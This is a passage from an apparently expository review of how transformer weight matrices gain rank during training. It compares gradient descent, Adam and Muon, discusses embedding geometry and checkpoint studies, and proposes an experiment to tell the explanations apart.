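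The architecture was the same throughout, so the data caused the difference. When order 0 is uninformative, the directions that separate the numbers have no linear growth term near zero. With the activation z + z², they grow from a product of two input embeddings and an answer vector, all of which are small. The wait before they grow is therefore proportional to a power of 1/α, as in linear attention with separate key and query weights, rather than to log(1/α). A slight imbalance in the answers restores a linear term and can shorten the wait considerably.

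A second test freezes the input embeddings. Yao and colleagues gave every number a fixed random vector and trained only a common scale for these vectors, along with the rest of the network. On modular addition, this network learned faster at first than one with trainable embeddings. Random vectors distinguish the numbers from the start, whereas early training on order-0 statistics moves trainable vectors towards a common direction. The network learned even faster with fixed vectors built from order-1 statistics. Comparing fixed with trainable embeddings resembles comparing merged with factorized memories, because fixing the embeddings removes one trained factor from the product.

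The activation also limits which combinations the network can learn. Another test used the activation zᴷ and sums of L numbers, with K from 1 to 6 and L from 2 to 4. The network learned the task only when K was at least L. Otherwise the number vectors collapsed into one direction. In a short run, this collapse can look like an early plateau, but further training does not end it.

A model can learn well-organized embeddings and still fail its task. On modular addition, a model with attention but no MLP block developed the order-1 pattern in its embeddings, but its remaining layers could not turn that pattern into the right answer. An embedding can therefore acquire new structure without any drop in the loss.

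### Evidence from a language model, and the missing rank measurements

Yao and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer with about 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, code and mathematics. For the 200 most frequent tokens, they measured how well similarities between embeddings correlated with similarities between next-token distributions. The correlation rose quickly from near zero, peaked early in training, then declined to a stable positive level. The early peak matches the theory's prediction that embeddings reflect next-token statistics most closely near the start of training.

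The evidence for the next step, to order-1 statistics, is weaker. These statistics record which token comes next and which others appeared earlier in the text. To compare them with the embeddings, the researchers fitted a weighted sum over the earlier tokens at every checkpoint and tested it on tokens left out of the fit. The error fell early and stayed low. But giving every earlier token the same weight roughly recovers the order-0 statistics, so the fitted sum can match the embeddings even when order 0 dominates. The low error therefore shows that order 1 describes the later embeddings well, but not when the embeddings acquired the additional information.

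Neither paper reports the rank or stable rank of the embeddings over time. They use cosine similarities and two- or three-dimensional projections instead. The collapse of all the number vectors into one direction suggests a matrix close to rank 1, and the later ring needs at least two dimensions. But a projection cannot show how many further directions are present or whether they appeared one by one. The singular values of the score matrix in the next-word simulations are closer to a rank measurement, but those simulations use free context vectors instead of a full transformer.

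### Storing a graph in the embeddings

Trainable embeddings can also represent relations between items that never occur together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied this with path-star graphs, in which several paths of equal length run outwards from a central node. A transformer first had to memorize the edges. Then, given the node at the end of a path, it had to produce the whole path starting from the centre.

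The first step is the hard one because lookup storage keeps each edge as a separate association, so the model must trace the path backwards from its end to find the right neighbour of the centre. The transformers nevertheless succeeded on paths held out from the path-finding examples. Their embeddings placed nodes on the same path near one another, so choosing the first step only required comparing the end node with the neighbours of the centre.

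A small graph shows how one direction can contain this information. Take a centre with two paths of three nodes each, which together form a line of seven nodes. The graph Laplacian is a matrix that records which nodes are neighbours. Its slowest-varying eigenvector, apart from the constant one, has the entries

0.97, 0.78, 0.43, 0, −0.43, −0.78, −0.97

The end node on the left has the value 0.97. The neighbour of the centre on the same path has 0.43, and the neighbour on the other path has −0.43. Multiplying these two values by 0.97 gives 0.42 and −0.42, so a single comparison identifies the correct path, even though the end node is not adjacent to either neighbour.

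Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied the origin of this geometry in Node2Vec, a relative of word2vec that trains each node's vector to predict its neighbours. The vectors moved towards the slowly varying eigenvectors of the graph even when the embedding was wide enough to store every edge separately and no penalty favoured low rank. They argue that the usual explanations, such as limited width, the demands of the path-finding task or a preference for the simplest solution, do not explain this result. In some cases the geometric solution was more complex than a lookup table that stored each edge separately.

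This argument rules out a rank limit imposed by the architecture, but the stage-by-stage account does not need one. Training from small weights can favour a few strong directions even at full width, just as a factorized memory with ample width inferred the missing languages in the cities task. The preference for slowly varying eigenvectors may be a related effect. Establishing this would require changing the starting scale and recording when each eigenvector appears, because directions that grow together could produce the same final geometry.

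The graph experiments are also limited to symbolic tasks, a few regular graph shapes, and small to moderate-sized transformers trained from scratch. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to natural language, where relations between items are less regular, and they say in their title that the cause of the geometry is still unclear.

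## What Adam and Muon do to the order of learning

Most results so far concern plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or, more recently, Muon. Both rescale the gradient before each step, so they can take steps of ordinary size near a saddle, where gradient descent takes tiny ones.

### The two update rules

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight matrix W. Adam keeps a running average of each entry of G and another of its square:

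M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G

V ← β₂V + (1 − β₂)G ⊙ G

W ← W − ηM/(√V + ε)

The square root and the division act entry by entry. The step size is η, the constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients lose weight in the averages, and ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. If the gradient changes slowly and its entries are much larger than ε, each entry of W moves up or down by about η per step. Theorists therefore often replace Adam with sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

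Muon works on the matrix as a whole. It keeps a running sum H ← μH + G, where μ is below 1, and writes H as s₁q₁r₁ᵀ + s₂q₂r₂ᵀ + … in its singular value decomposition. The update keeps the directions and sets every nonzero singular value to 1:

W ← W − η(q₁r₁ᵀ + q₂r₂ᵀ + …)

An exact decomposition at every step would be too slow. Practical versions of Muon instead approximate the result with about five Newton–Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplications (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, 2026).

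### Equal-sized updates near zero

For the aligned capitals memory, the negative gradient with respect to A is Σ pᵢ(1 − aᵢ)√aᵢ uᵢrᵢᵀ. Muon replaces all the coefficients in this sum with 1, so √aᵢ grows at a rate of 1 for every fact:

a(t) = (√a₀ + t)², until a reaches 1

The fact reaches half strength at time √½ − √a₀, which is 0.706 for a₀ = 0.000001 and 0.707 for a₀ = 10⁻¹², so the wait that grew with log(1/α) disappears. All three capitals are now learned together, without gaps between them, in a single drop of the loss, and the stable rank is 3 throughout.

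*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) derives this law for Muon and sign descent, along with versions for products of more than two factors. It approximates Adam by replacing the running averages of the gradient and its square with their current values. For two factors, integrating its equation for Adam shows that the learning time is the time under sign descent plus ε times the time under gradient flow. The table gives half-times for a₀ = 0.000001. Time is the number of steps times the step size, so only the pattern within each column is meaningful.

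| Fact | Frequency | Gradient flow | Adam, ε = 0.1 | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France–Paris | 0.5 | 13.8 | 2.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Japan–Tokyo | 0.3 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Kenya–Nairobi | 0.2 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A large ε therefore restores both the order and the logarithmic wait. With the usual ε, the second term matters only for extremely rare facts. It roughly doubles the time needed to learn a fact that appears in one of every ten million examples.

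These calculations leave out momentum, weight decay, minibatch noise and the error in Muon's approximate orthogonalization, and they assume the factors are already aligned with the data. The result for Adam also requires every token vector to lie along a coordinate axis, because taking the sign of each entry would otherwise mix the modes.

An optimizer that grows directions faster may not leave more of them in the final matrix, because it may also shrink unsupported directions faster. Suppose the initial product contains a direction of strength 0.01 that the data do not support. By the formulas of Sabanayagam and Lucey, gradient flow takes 4,950 units of time to shrink it to 0.0001, and Muon takes 0.09.

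### Direct tests in factorized models

The capitals all have the same final strength. When final strengths differ, Muon finishes learning the weakest mode first, because each mode takes a time equal to the square root of its final strength. For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, Muon finishes learning the distinctions within each pair at time 1.0, the distinction between animals and plants at 1.3, and what all four have in common at 1.6. Gradient flow learns these in the opposite order. The temporary mistake also changes direction under Muon, with the value for "salmon can fly" falling to about −0.26 before it returns to 0, whereas gradient flow raised it to nearly one half.

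*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) tests the order of learning from random initial weights. The experiment fits a product of two 32-by-32 matrices to a target with singular values 10, 5, 3.3 and so on down to 0.31. Gradient descent learned the largest singular value first and paused between modes. With Muon, all the singular values grew together and the smaller ones reached their targets first, with no intermediate saddles. At the paper's step size of 0.005, the equal-rate formula predicts that the smallest reaches its target after about 110 steps and the largest after about 630.

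Their Muon used exact orthogonalization and no momentum. They use calculations on small models and simulations to support their account of how random factors align, but they don't give a general proof. With a constant step size, the singular values keep oscillating around their targets, so the step size has to shrink for training to converge.

One of their small models suggests that Muon may still favour strong modes to some extent when the memory is narrow. If the inner width is 1, the gradient has only one singular value, and Muon changes only the gradient's length. In the version with one shared vector, training therefore follows the same path as gradient flow at a different speed, and the strongest mode still outgrows the others. In a head of width 128, Muon might similarly favour the strongest modes when filling the available directions, even if those directions then grow together.

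*To Use or not to Use Muon* gives a comparable result for linear attention with separate key and query weights. Under gradient flow, the direction with eigenvalue λ = 0.1 took 16 times as long to emerge as the one with λ = 0.4. Under idealized Muon, learning time is proportional to λ^(−1/3) in the limit of long prompts, so the ratio is only 1.6. The direction with higher variance (larger λ) still finishes first because its final weight is smaller.

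The same paper reports that losing the sequence can hurt generalization. A linear network was trained to translate four items between seven input formats and seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 format combinations. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches, produced a hidden layer of rank about 4 and handled the unseen combinations. The idealized Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the others, and its hidden layer had a higher effective rank. On a task of counting around a cycle in steps of different sizes, a two-layer softmax transformer also generalized worse when trained with the full Muon algorithm than with stochastic gradient descent.

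### How small batches change the order

Muon can equalize how fast two facts are learned only if both appear in the same gradient. Suppose each batch contains one random example from the capitals data and there is no momentum. Each step then strengthens one fact by a fixed amount, so √a grows at an average rate equal to the fact's frequency. France reaches half strength at time 1.4, Japan at 2.4 and Kenya at 3.5. The facts are again learned in order of frequency, but without the logarithmic wait. With ten examples per batch, most batches contain all three facts, and they reach half strength at 0.71, 0.73 and 0.79.

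Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, studied a different kind of noise. They added random Gaussian errors to the gradient, with a variance proportional to the loss. When the errors are large compared with the signal, the sign of a noisy value is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The average update then becomes proportional to the true gradient again, and a mode of strength λ obeys

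da/dt = √a(λ − a)

in a rescaled time. From a tiny start, it reaches half its final strength at about 1.76/√λ. Strong modes again come first, but the gaps are smaller than under gradient flow, and the time stays finite as the start shrinks to zero. In their simulations of matrix factorization, small batches separated the modes more clearly than this formula predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that real batch noise has a low-rank structure that the Gaussian errors lack. The separation also persisted when they added momentum.

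In transformers, final rank rose with batch size. In a small vision transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet, the effective rank of the key-query product was about 42 per cent higher with the largest batch than with the smallest. The change was much smaller in a language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens. Quadrupling its batch raised the sum of its matrices' effective ranks by 0.6 per cent at a fixed step size and by 0.3 per cent when the step size grew with the batch. These measurements come from the end of training, so they do not show whether rank grew in stages.

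Small batches do not guarantee low rank either. The translation experiment used them, and the idealized Muon still memorized the training combinations.

### Factual recall with two merged pairs

*Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) returns to the factual-recall task in which gradient flow learned the relation before the subject. Its model also merges both attention pairs, so it is partly factorized and has the same saddle at zero under gradient flow.

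With S subjects and R relations, the subject takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn as the relation under gradient flow, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a simulation with 64 subjects and 16 relations, the ratio was about 2. Under an idealized Muon it was close to 1, so the relation-only phase nearly disappeared. The learning times also contain the logarithm of the inverse starting size under gradient flow, but not under Muon. These results support the equal-rate calculation in a model with cross-entropy and attention, although the proof requires a symmetric start with equal positive weights for subjects and relations.

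The order in which sign descent, used here as a substitute for Adam, learns subjects and relations depends on the choice of token vectors. If every token vector has a single nonzero entry, sign descent learns subjects and relations in similar times. With other orthonormal vectors, it can have a long relation-first phase or learn the subject first. Gradient flow and Muon do not have this dependence, because rotating all the token vectors only rotates the weights. The prediction that Adam learns all modes together therefore holds only in suitable coordinates.

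### Merged memories and rare facts

The merged memory in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* has no saddle to escape, so any benefit from Muon comes from treating frequent and rare facts more evenly. With K facts and cross-entropy, the loss on fact i after a long time t is about 1/(pᵢt) under gradient descent, where pᵢ is the fact's frequency, and about Ke^(−t) for every fact under Muon without momentum.

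The paper also analyzes data with some random wrong answers and frequencies that follow a power law. When frequency is proportional to 1/k^1.6, the avoidable part of the loss falls no faster than t^−0.375 in time t under gradient descent, and as t^−2 under Muon, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient descent exponent matches the earlier calculation for squared error.

Wang and colleagues also use a merged memory in the theoretical part of their paper. In their main example, one fifth of the facts make up 80 per cent of the data, so each common fact is 16 times as frequent as a rare one. One gradient step from zero raises the right answer's lead 16 times as much for common facts as for rare ones. With 1,000 facts, a step large enough to give the common facts a probability of 99 per cent leaves the rare ones at about 0.2 per cent. One Muon step brings both groups to nearly the same probability.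 Whether sign descent does so depends on the token vectors.

The capitals calculation shows that the equal treatment of frequencies carries over to the aligned factorized memory, but the convergence rates may not, because they depend on the merged matrix and the loss. Neither analysis can show whether Muon removes plateaus.

### Value-output and MLP weights in a language model

Wang and colleagues' experiments involve factorized memories, because the output and value matrices were separate. The researchers trained a 160-million-parameter language model on web text for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest.

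| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Key and query | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| Value, output and both MLP layers | 3.586 |
| All attention and MLP matrices | 3.565 |

Using Muon for the value, output and MLP matrices, the usual candidates for storing facts, gave 94 per cent of the full improvement. Using it for the key and query matrices alone gave 9 per cent. In a separate test on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, both optimizers learned the frequently mentioned people well, but Muon learned the rarely mentioned ones much better.

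Wang and colleagues also tracked the singular values of the value-output weights and the second MLP layer during training, over ten random starts. They measured how evenly these values were spread partly by effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized squared singular values. Muon's weights had more evenly spread singular values than Adam's from the beginning of training, and this result varied little between starts. Adam's singular values fluctuated considerably during training.

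This fits the equal-rate calculation but does not directly test stage-by-stage growth. The spectra include the random initial weights, and a summary of how evenly the singular values are spread does not show when each learned direction appeared.

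## Rank measurements in trained transformers

In 2023, Boix-Adserà and colleagues measured the rank of attention products during ordinary training, without the diagonal weights and tiny initial values that their theorem requires. They trained vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches, on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained the language model GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained every layer, and the main runs used the Adam optimizer, cross-entropy loss, default initial weights and no weight decay.

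### Subtracting the initial weights

Default initial weights are large enough to hide what a head learns. In the CIFAR models, the running vector has 512 numbers and each head has width 128. If the initial entries are independent Gaussians, the key-query product has a stable rank of about 41 before training. If training adds one direction, orthogonal to the random ones and twice as strong as the strongest of them, the stable rank of the whole product falls to about 11. With four such directions, it falls to about 14. The change from the initial product has a stable rank of exactly 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

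Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore subtracted the initial product from the current one and reported the stable rank of the difference. They did this for the key-query product and for a product that most of the paper prints as value times query. This is almost certainly a misprint for value times output, because the paper's definition of an attention head multiplies the value matrix by the output matrix and its diagonal example pairs the same two. The plots for the one-head experiment and for GPT-2 are also labeled "value times output".

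On all four datasets, the stable rank of both differences rose gradually and stayed small. It rose more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR models also showed a gradual rise when trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. The Adam result is slightly at odds with the saddle explanation, because all directions grow together in the aligned calculation for Adam. Small batches can make the directions grow one after another again, but the rise may also have causes unrelated to saddles.

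Another test on CIFAR-10 varied the initialization scale in a model with six layers and eight heads per layer, each of width 128. The researchers multiplied all initial weights by a common factor, except those of the first map, from image patches to vectors, which kept their usual scale. With smaller factors, the change had a lower stable rank at the end of training in the three layers they report. The leading directions also emerged more distinctly one after another in a randomly chosen head of the second layer.

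This is the paper's best evidence that initialization matters in a practical architecture, since the data and the optimizer stay the same. But it does not isolate the effect of the matrix products inside the attention heads, because the common scaling factor also shrinks the MLP weights, and no run merges the key and query matrices, or the value and output matrices, into one.

### Rank growth in feed-forward layers

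In *InRank*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the feed-forward (MLP) layers. They subtracted the initial value from each weight matrix separately and did not multiply matrices together. Their theorem subtracts the initial strength from the logistic curve of the two-matrix memory, so it covers initial strengths of any size. The factors must still be aligned with the modes, and the wait before half strength vanishes once the initial strength is half the final strength. The theorem therefore allows larger initial weights but does not show that rank still grows in steps when they are used.

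The training algorithm represents each MLP matrix as W₀ + UV. The initial matrix W₀ stays frozen, while U and V start with two inner dimensions and tiny weights. The algorithm repeatedly computes the singular values of UV and adds inner dimensions until the "explained ratio" reaches 0.9. To compute this ratio, it divides the variance of the 100 singular values just beyond the current rank by the variance of those values and all larger ones, then subtracts the result from 1.

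Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikitext-103. They let the rank grow during the first of 100 epochs and then held it constant. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token), where lower is better.

| GPT-2 size | Full rank | Rank chosen | Perplexity at full rank | Perplexity with growing rank | Perplexity with the chosen rank from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
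| Small | 768 | 254 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| Medium | 1,024 | 286 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| Large | 1,280 | 312 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.8 |

A quarter to a third of the full rank was enough. Growing the rank during training helped little, since starting at the chosen rank raised perplexity by only 0.1 to 0.4.

The chosen ranks partly reflect the algorithm. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the small model's rank from 254 to 152 and raises its perplexity from 19.6 to 20.2. The growth phase adds dimensions but never removes any. UV is itself a factorized memory, and U and V start near zero, so the algorithm builds in conditions for stage-by-stage growth that ordinary training may lack.

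The researchers also plotted the singular values of the change under ordinary training. In a transformer's feed-forward layers, a few values grew while the rest stayed near zero. In its attention layers, all of them rose above zero. This can be consistent with the low stable rank that Boix-Adserà and colleagues found in attention, because rank counts every nonzero direction equally, while stable rank gives weak directions little weight. For example, a change with one singular value of 10 and 63 values of 1 has rank 64 but a stable rank of 1.63. Also, one group measured single matrices and the other measured products of matrices.

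### Why the full weights have high rank

Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite a finding by Yu and Wu that trained transformer weights are not low-rank. Later measurements support this. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the query, key, value and output matrices of every head in GPT-2 small have rank 64, the maximum for their shape. Their effective rank, calculated here without squaring the singular values, is also close to 64 on average, though it is noticeably lower in some heads, particularly for the output matrix. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes that the products of a head's weight matrices also have all 64 singular values nonzero, but their effective rank is often far smaller.

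A low-rank change added to a full-rank start gives a full-rank matrix, so these findings are compatible with a low-rank change. The rank of the matrix and the rank of the change can even move in opposite directions, as in the example where the stable rank fell from 41 to 11. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the stable rank of attention matrices dropped sharply early in language pretraining and then levelled off. *MSign* (2026) derives that stable rank falls when gradients are aligned with the singular directions of the weights, because every singular value grows but the largest grows proportionally faster.

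Other studies of full weights also describe uneven growth. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracked the seventh-layer MLP in four models from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Some singular values grew much more than others, and the spectrum contracted as training continued. A smaller proportion of the singular values became large in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter model.

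The spectrum can also settle while the directions are still changing. In GPT-2 and LLaMA models, *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) found that the relative sizes of the singular values came close to their final pattern long before the weights themselves did. The study measured closeness by cosine similarity, which can be high even for lists of positive numbers that differ substantially. For example, the spectra (3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1) have a similarity of 0.93, although their stable ranks are 1.56 and 3. Still, a flat rank curve does not mean that a matrix has stopped changing.

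*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) measures how the weights change between consecutive checkpoints in models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters, which is closer to the quantity of interest. Ordinary training produced many small singular values in the changes to the value and output matrices, and methods that force the weights into a low-rank form left out many of them. These matrices, which are the most like the memory W, therefore gain a long tail of weak directions in ordinary training, and this tail can be present even when the stable rank is low.

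### What checkpoints show about the order of learning

Researchers have also followed public checkpoints and custom training runs to see when particular knowledge appears. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) and *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) study token vectors. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines reinforcement learning, which rewards a trained model for good answers.

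| Study | Matrix | Measure | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and Prince | Input and output embeddings | Agreement between distances in the embedding and in other word data | 153 of Pythia-12B, 186 of OLMo-7B |
| He and colleagues | Unembedding | Sparse dictionary of directions, fitted to all checkpoints at once | 32 each of Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and OLMo-2-7B |
| Zucchet and colleagues | No weight matrix; attention patterns | Loss on facts, with no rank measure | Snapshots of their own eight-layer models |
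| Cai and colleagues | Change in each weight matrix from the base model | Accuracy with only the strongest singular direction | Several during each reinforcement-learning run |

Within 10,000 training steps, the embeddings in Pythia-12B matched human judgements of word similarity almost as closely as they did at the end of training. Their agreement with grammatical categories peaked after about 15 per cent of training. Frequent words settled first, and of the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 lost all trace of their random initial arrangement. Papadimitriou and Prince could not separate the effects of frequency and grammatical function, since words such as "the" and "of" are both common and grammatical. The capitals example predicts that frequent items are learned first, but a merged memory also learns in that order.

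He and colleagues searched the unembedding for periods in which several kinds of change coincided. They found one in all three Pythia models, from about step 512 to 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of training. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, a simple classifier could recognize all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of the unembedding matrix. OLMo-2-7B changed most between 1 and 3 per cent of its main training phase, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

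So many categories appear in one short period that the change looks more like a single broad one than a series of rank-one increases. But Pythia has no public checkpoints between training steps 512 and 1,000, so the evidence is too coarse to rule out separate increases.

*Learning to Read Out* also gives a reason not to date learning by the model's answers alone. A token's score is the inner product of the final hidden state h and the token's vector w, so between two checkpoints it changes by

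Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a classifier could tell almost perfectly from the hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. In small models trained for comparison, multiplying the unembedding's learning rate by four moved the typical peak of the unembedding's features from step 64 to step 32, and dividing it by four moved the peak to step 128. A pause in improvement can therefore end when one factor catches up with the other, even if the hidden state has contained the information for some time.

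The dimension of a model's activations, the vectors it computes while reading text, does not rise steadily either. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) found that one measure of this dimension in Pythia-1.4B dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also describes three phases in Pythia and OLMo-2 models.

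In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) trained small character-level models and found that the query vectors spread over more dimensions while the key vectors usually contracted. Public checkpoints of larger models did not all show this trend. Query and key vectors are activations, which depend on the text as well as the weights, so these results do not contradict a rising rank in the weight change, but they cannot replace a measurement of it.

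### A plateau before individual facts

Zucchet and colleagues come closest to connecting a plateau with specific facts. Each invented person in their data had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and they tested the model on new sentences about the same people. The model first learned how common each answer was. Its loss then plateaued at the best level possible without information about individuals, before the model learned who had which attributes. This plateau resembles the relation-only phase that Nichani and colleagues found in a one-head model.

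An intervention supports the idea that attention has to develop first. The researchers saved a reference model's attention patterns at different times, then trained new models with those patterns in place of their own. Patterns from later in the plateau generally made learning faster, and patterns saved after the plateau eliminated it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than untrained ones, probably because early training shifts attention towards words that indicate the type of attribute and away from the person's name. Supplying fixed attention patterns removes one trained factor from the product, much as merging does. However, recurrent networks went through the same three phases, so the products inside attention heads cannot be the only cause.

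The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for this. The weights may be near a saddle, or the model may need to train on several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that individual. They take the near-proportional growth as support for the second, but a saddle would also produce it. In the growth equations for the model of Nichani and colleagues, a name's growth rate is proportional to its frequency, so doubling the number of people doubles the wait. Those equations assume gradient flow, while this experiment used a variant of Adam. But rare names should also take longer to learn under Adam if each batch contains only a few of the people.

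Making some people more common in the training data shortened the plateau, presumably because the attention patterns learned from them also worked for the others. A model can therefore store a whole population's attributes after a single plateau. Nobody measured whether the rank of any matrix rose by one or by several hundred when the plateau ended.

### One dominant direction in reinforcement learning

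Cai and colleagues measured the effect of individual singular directions in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the change in each weight matrix during reinforcement learning, kept only its strongest singular direction, rescaled that to the size of the whole change and added it to the original model. The resulting models reached 99 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy on average. This figure is a ratio of accuracies, not the share of the improvement recovered. If training raises accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, the original model already has 75 per cent of the final accuracy, and a model at 79.2 per cent has 99 per cent of the final accuracy but only 96 per cent of the improvement.

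The strongest direction was slightly less sufficient early in the run than later, and it moved along a nearly straight path. When rank grows from a small start, by contrast, one direction appears first and others join it after pauses. These runs begin from trained weights, far from zero, so there is no particular reason to expect the same stages. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) did not give the rank-one result, and their changes were ten to a hundred times as large, so low rank is not a general property of further training.

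### Other ways for rank to rise

A smooth rise in stable rank is weaker evidence for stage-by-stage growth than a series of steps would be. Part of the smoothness in the 2023 curves may come from averaging over the heads in each layer. If eight heads each jumped from a stable rank of 1 to 2 at a different time, the average would rise in eight steps of 1/8. The solved model predicts only a few distinct stages for power-law data, so a smooth curve does not refute the model.

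Adding up gradients can raise rank without any saddle. Zhao and colleagues point out that the total change in a weight matrix is a sum of updates, and that individual gradients tend to be low-rank. Suppose every training step adds a part of size 1 along one fixed direction and a part of size 10 along a new direction, orthogonal to all the others. The stable rank of the sum is 5.25 after 5 steps and 11 after 10, although training has learned only one thing. It falls to 2 after 100 steps because the fixed direction accumulates and the others do not. Real gradient noise is less extreme, but it could account for part of a measured rise in rank.

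Random-matrix theory suggests another mechanism. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) treats a trained matrix as a random initial matrix plus low-rank updates. In this model, a learned direction produces a separate singular value only once its strength passes a threshold set by the initial matrix. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) shows how several such values can emerge as updates accumulate, and defines the time when the first one appears.

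A merged memory could then seem to gain rank in steps even though its strengths rise continuously, as it did when only singular values above one half were counted. Subtracting the initial weights removes the random component they contribute, but noise from small batches adds another.

Head width also complicates the count, because it caps the rank of each product. Subtracting the initial product doubles this cap, to 256 for the CIFAR models, because the initial and later products can occupy different directions. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) found that the number of facts a one-layer model can store depends more on value-output width than on key-query width.

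The doubling also affects small changes. If training adds one direction to the key matrix and one to the query matrix, their product generally changes by a matrix of rank 2. If both matrices started near zero, the same additions would change the product by a matrix of only rank 1. The theorem's limit of one new direction per stage therefore does not directly limit the rank of the change from default initial weights.

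### Weak directions that affect predictions

Stable rank gives little weight to weak directions, which is a problem if those directions matter. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether they do in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu sorted the directions of the final hidden state by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them and divided them into twenty equal groups. Xu then replaced the state's component in one group with its average over other documents and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length.

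Changes in the weakest 5 per cent of directions moved the scores less than random changes did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much. This is because a prediction depends mostly on score differences between the few most likely tokens, and the weakest directions contain a large share of those differences. For example, if Paris and Lyon are tied at 50 per cent each, raising one score by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 makes the probabilities 73 and 27 per cent. The same change to two very unlikely tokens moves the scores equally far but has almost no effect on the prediction.

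The effect varied considerably across documents. The weakest directions had a larger total effect on the prediction than the random changes in only 47 to 68 per cent of documents, depending on the model. The result also concerns the unembedding, not the learned change in an attention head. But it shows that a small singular value does not always mean a small effect.

Rank is also a poor predictor of a whole model's performance. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that loss on familiar kinds of text predicted performance on new kinds better than the effective rank of the unembedding did. Some models with 4 million parameters performed well despite an extremely low effective rank, but became much worse when the researchers stored their weights with fewer bits, possibly because rounding errors obscured weak directions that the predictions depended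 on.

### A measurement that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would train a small transformer on invented facts with chosen frequencies, so that theorists could calculate the modes and their strengths in advance. It would save checkpoints every few steps during each drop in the loss. For every head, it would record the stable rank and how much of the change in the output-value product lies along each calculated mode.

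One version of the model would keep the output and value matrices separate, and another would merge them. Both would start with the same product, and the inner width would be large enough for them to express the same maps. Since attention forms another product with the output-value matrix, each version would also need a run with fixed attention patterns, as in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment. Plain stochastic gradient descent should be tried before Adam, because Adam can remove the pauses by itself.

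Varying the initial scale gives a numerical test. In the solved model, making the factors' initial entries ten times smaller delays a mode of strength s by ln(10)/s. The gap between the half-times of modes with strengths 0.5 and 0.3 should therefore grow by 3.1 units of time. If a random-matrix threshold causes the apparent steps, smaller initial weights should have the opposite effect, because there would be less noise to hide each direction. The table lists each explanation's predictions with fixed attention.

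| Cause of the rising rank | Smaller initial weights | Merged output-value matrix | Same data in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddles of the product | Longer pauses and wider gaps | No pauses | Same directions |
| Unequal frequencies alone | Little change | Same order, smooth growth | Same directions |
| Random-matrix threshold | Directions visible earlier | Directions still appear one by one | Same directions |
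| Accumulated gradient noise | Little change | Rank still rises | Different directions |

The last part of the experiment would remove each new direction from the weights and test which facts the model loses. It would then add the direction to an earlier checkpoint and test whether that is enough for the model to recall those facts. If a step in rank stores a group of associations, both changes should specifically affect the group that the calculated mode predicts, even when the direction is weak. A direction made of accumulated noise should affect no particular group.

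Such interventions are practical. Gupta and colleagues made attention more diffuse by resetting the singular values of the key matrices to their initial values every 100 training steps, and sharper by shrinking the smaller singular values. Researchers could also run the removal test on Pythia models, but determining when each stage occurs would require new training runs with more frequent checkpoints.
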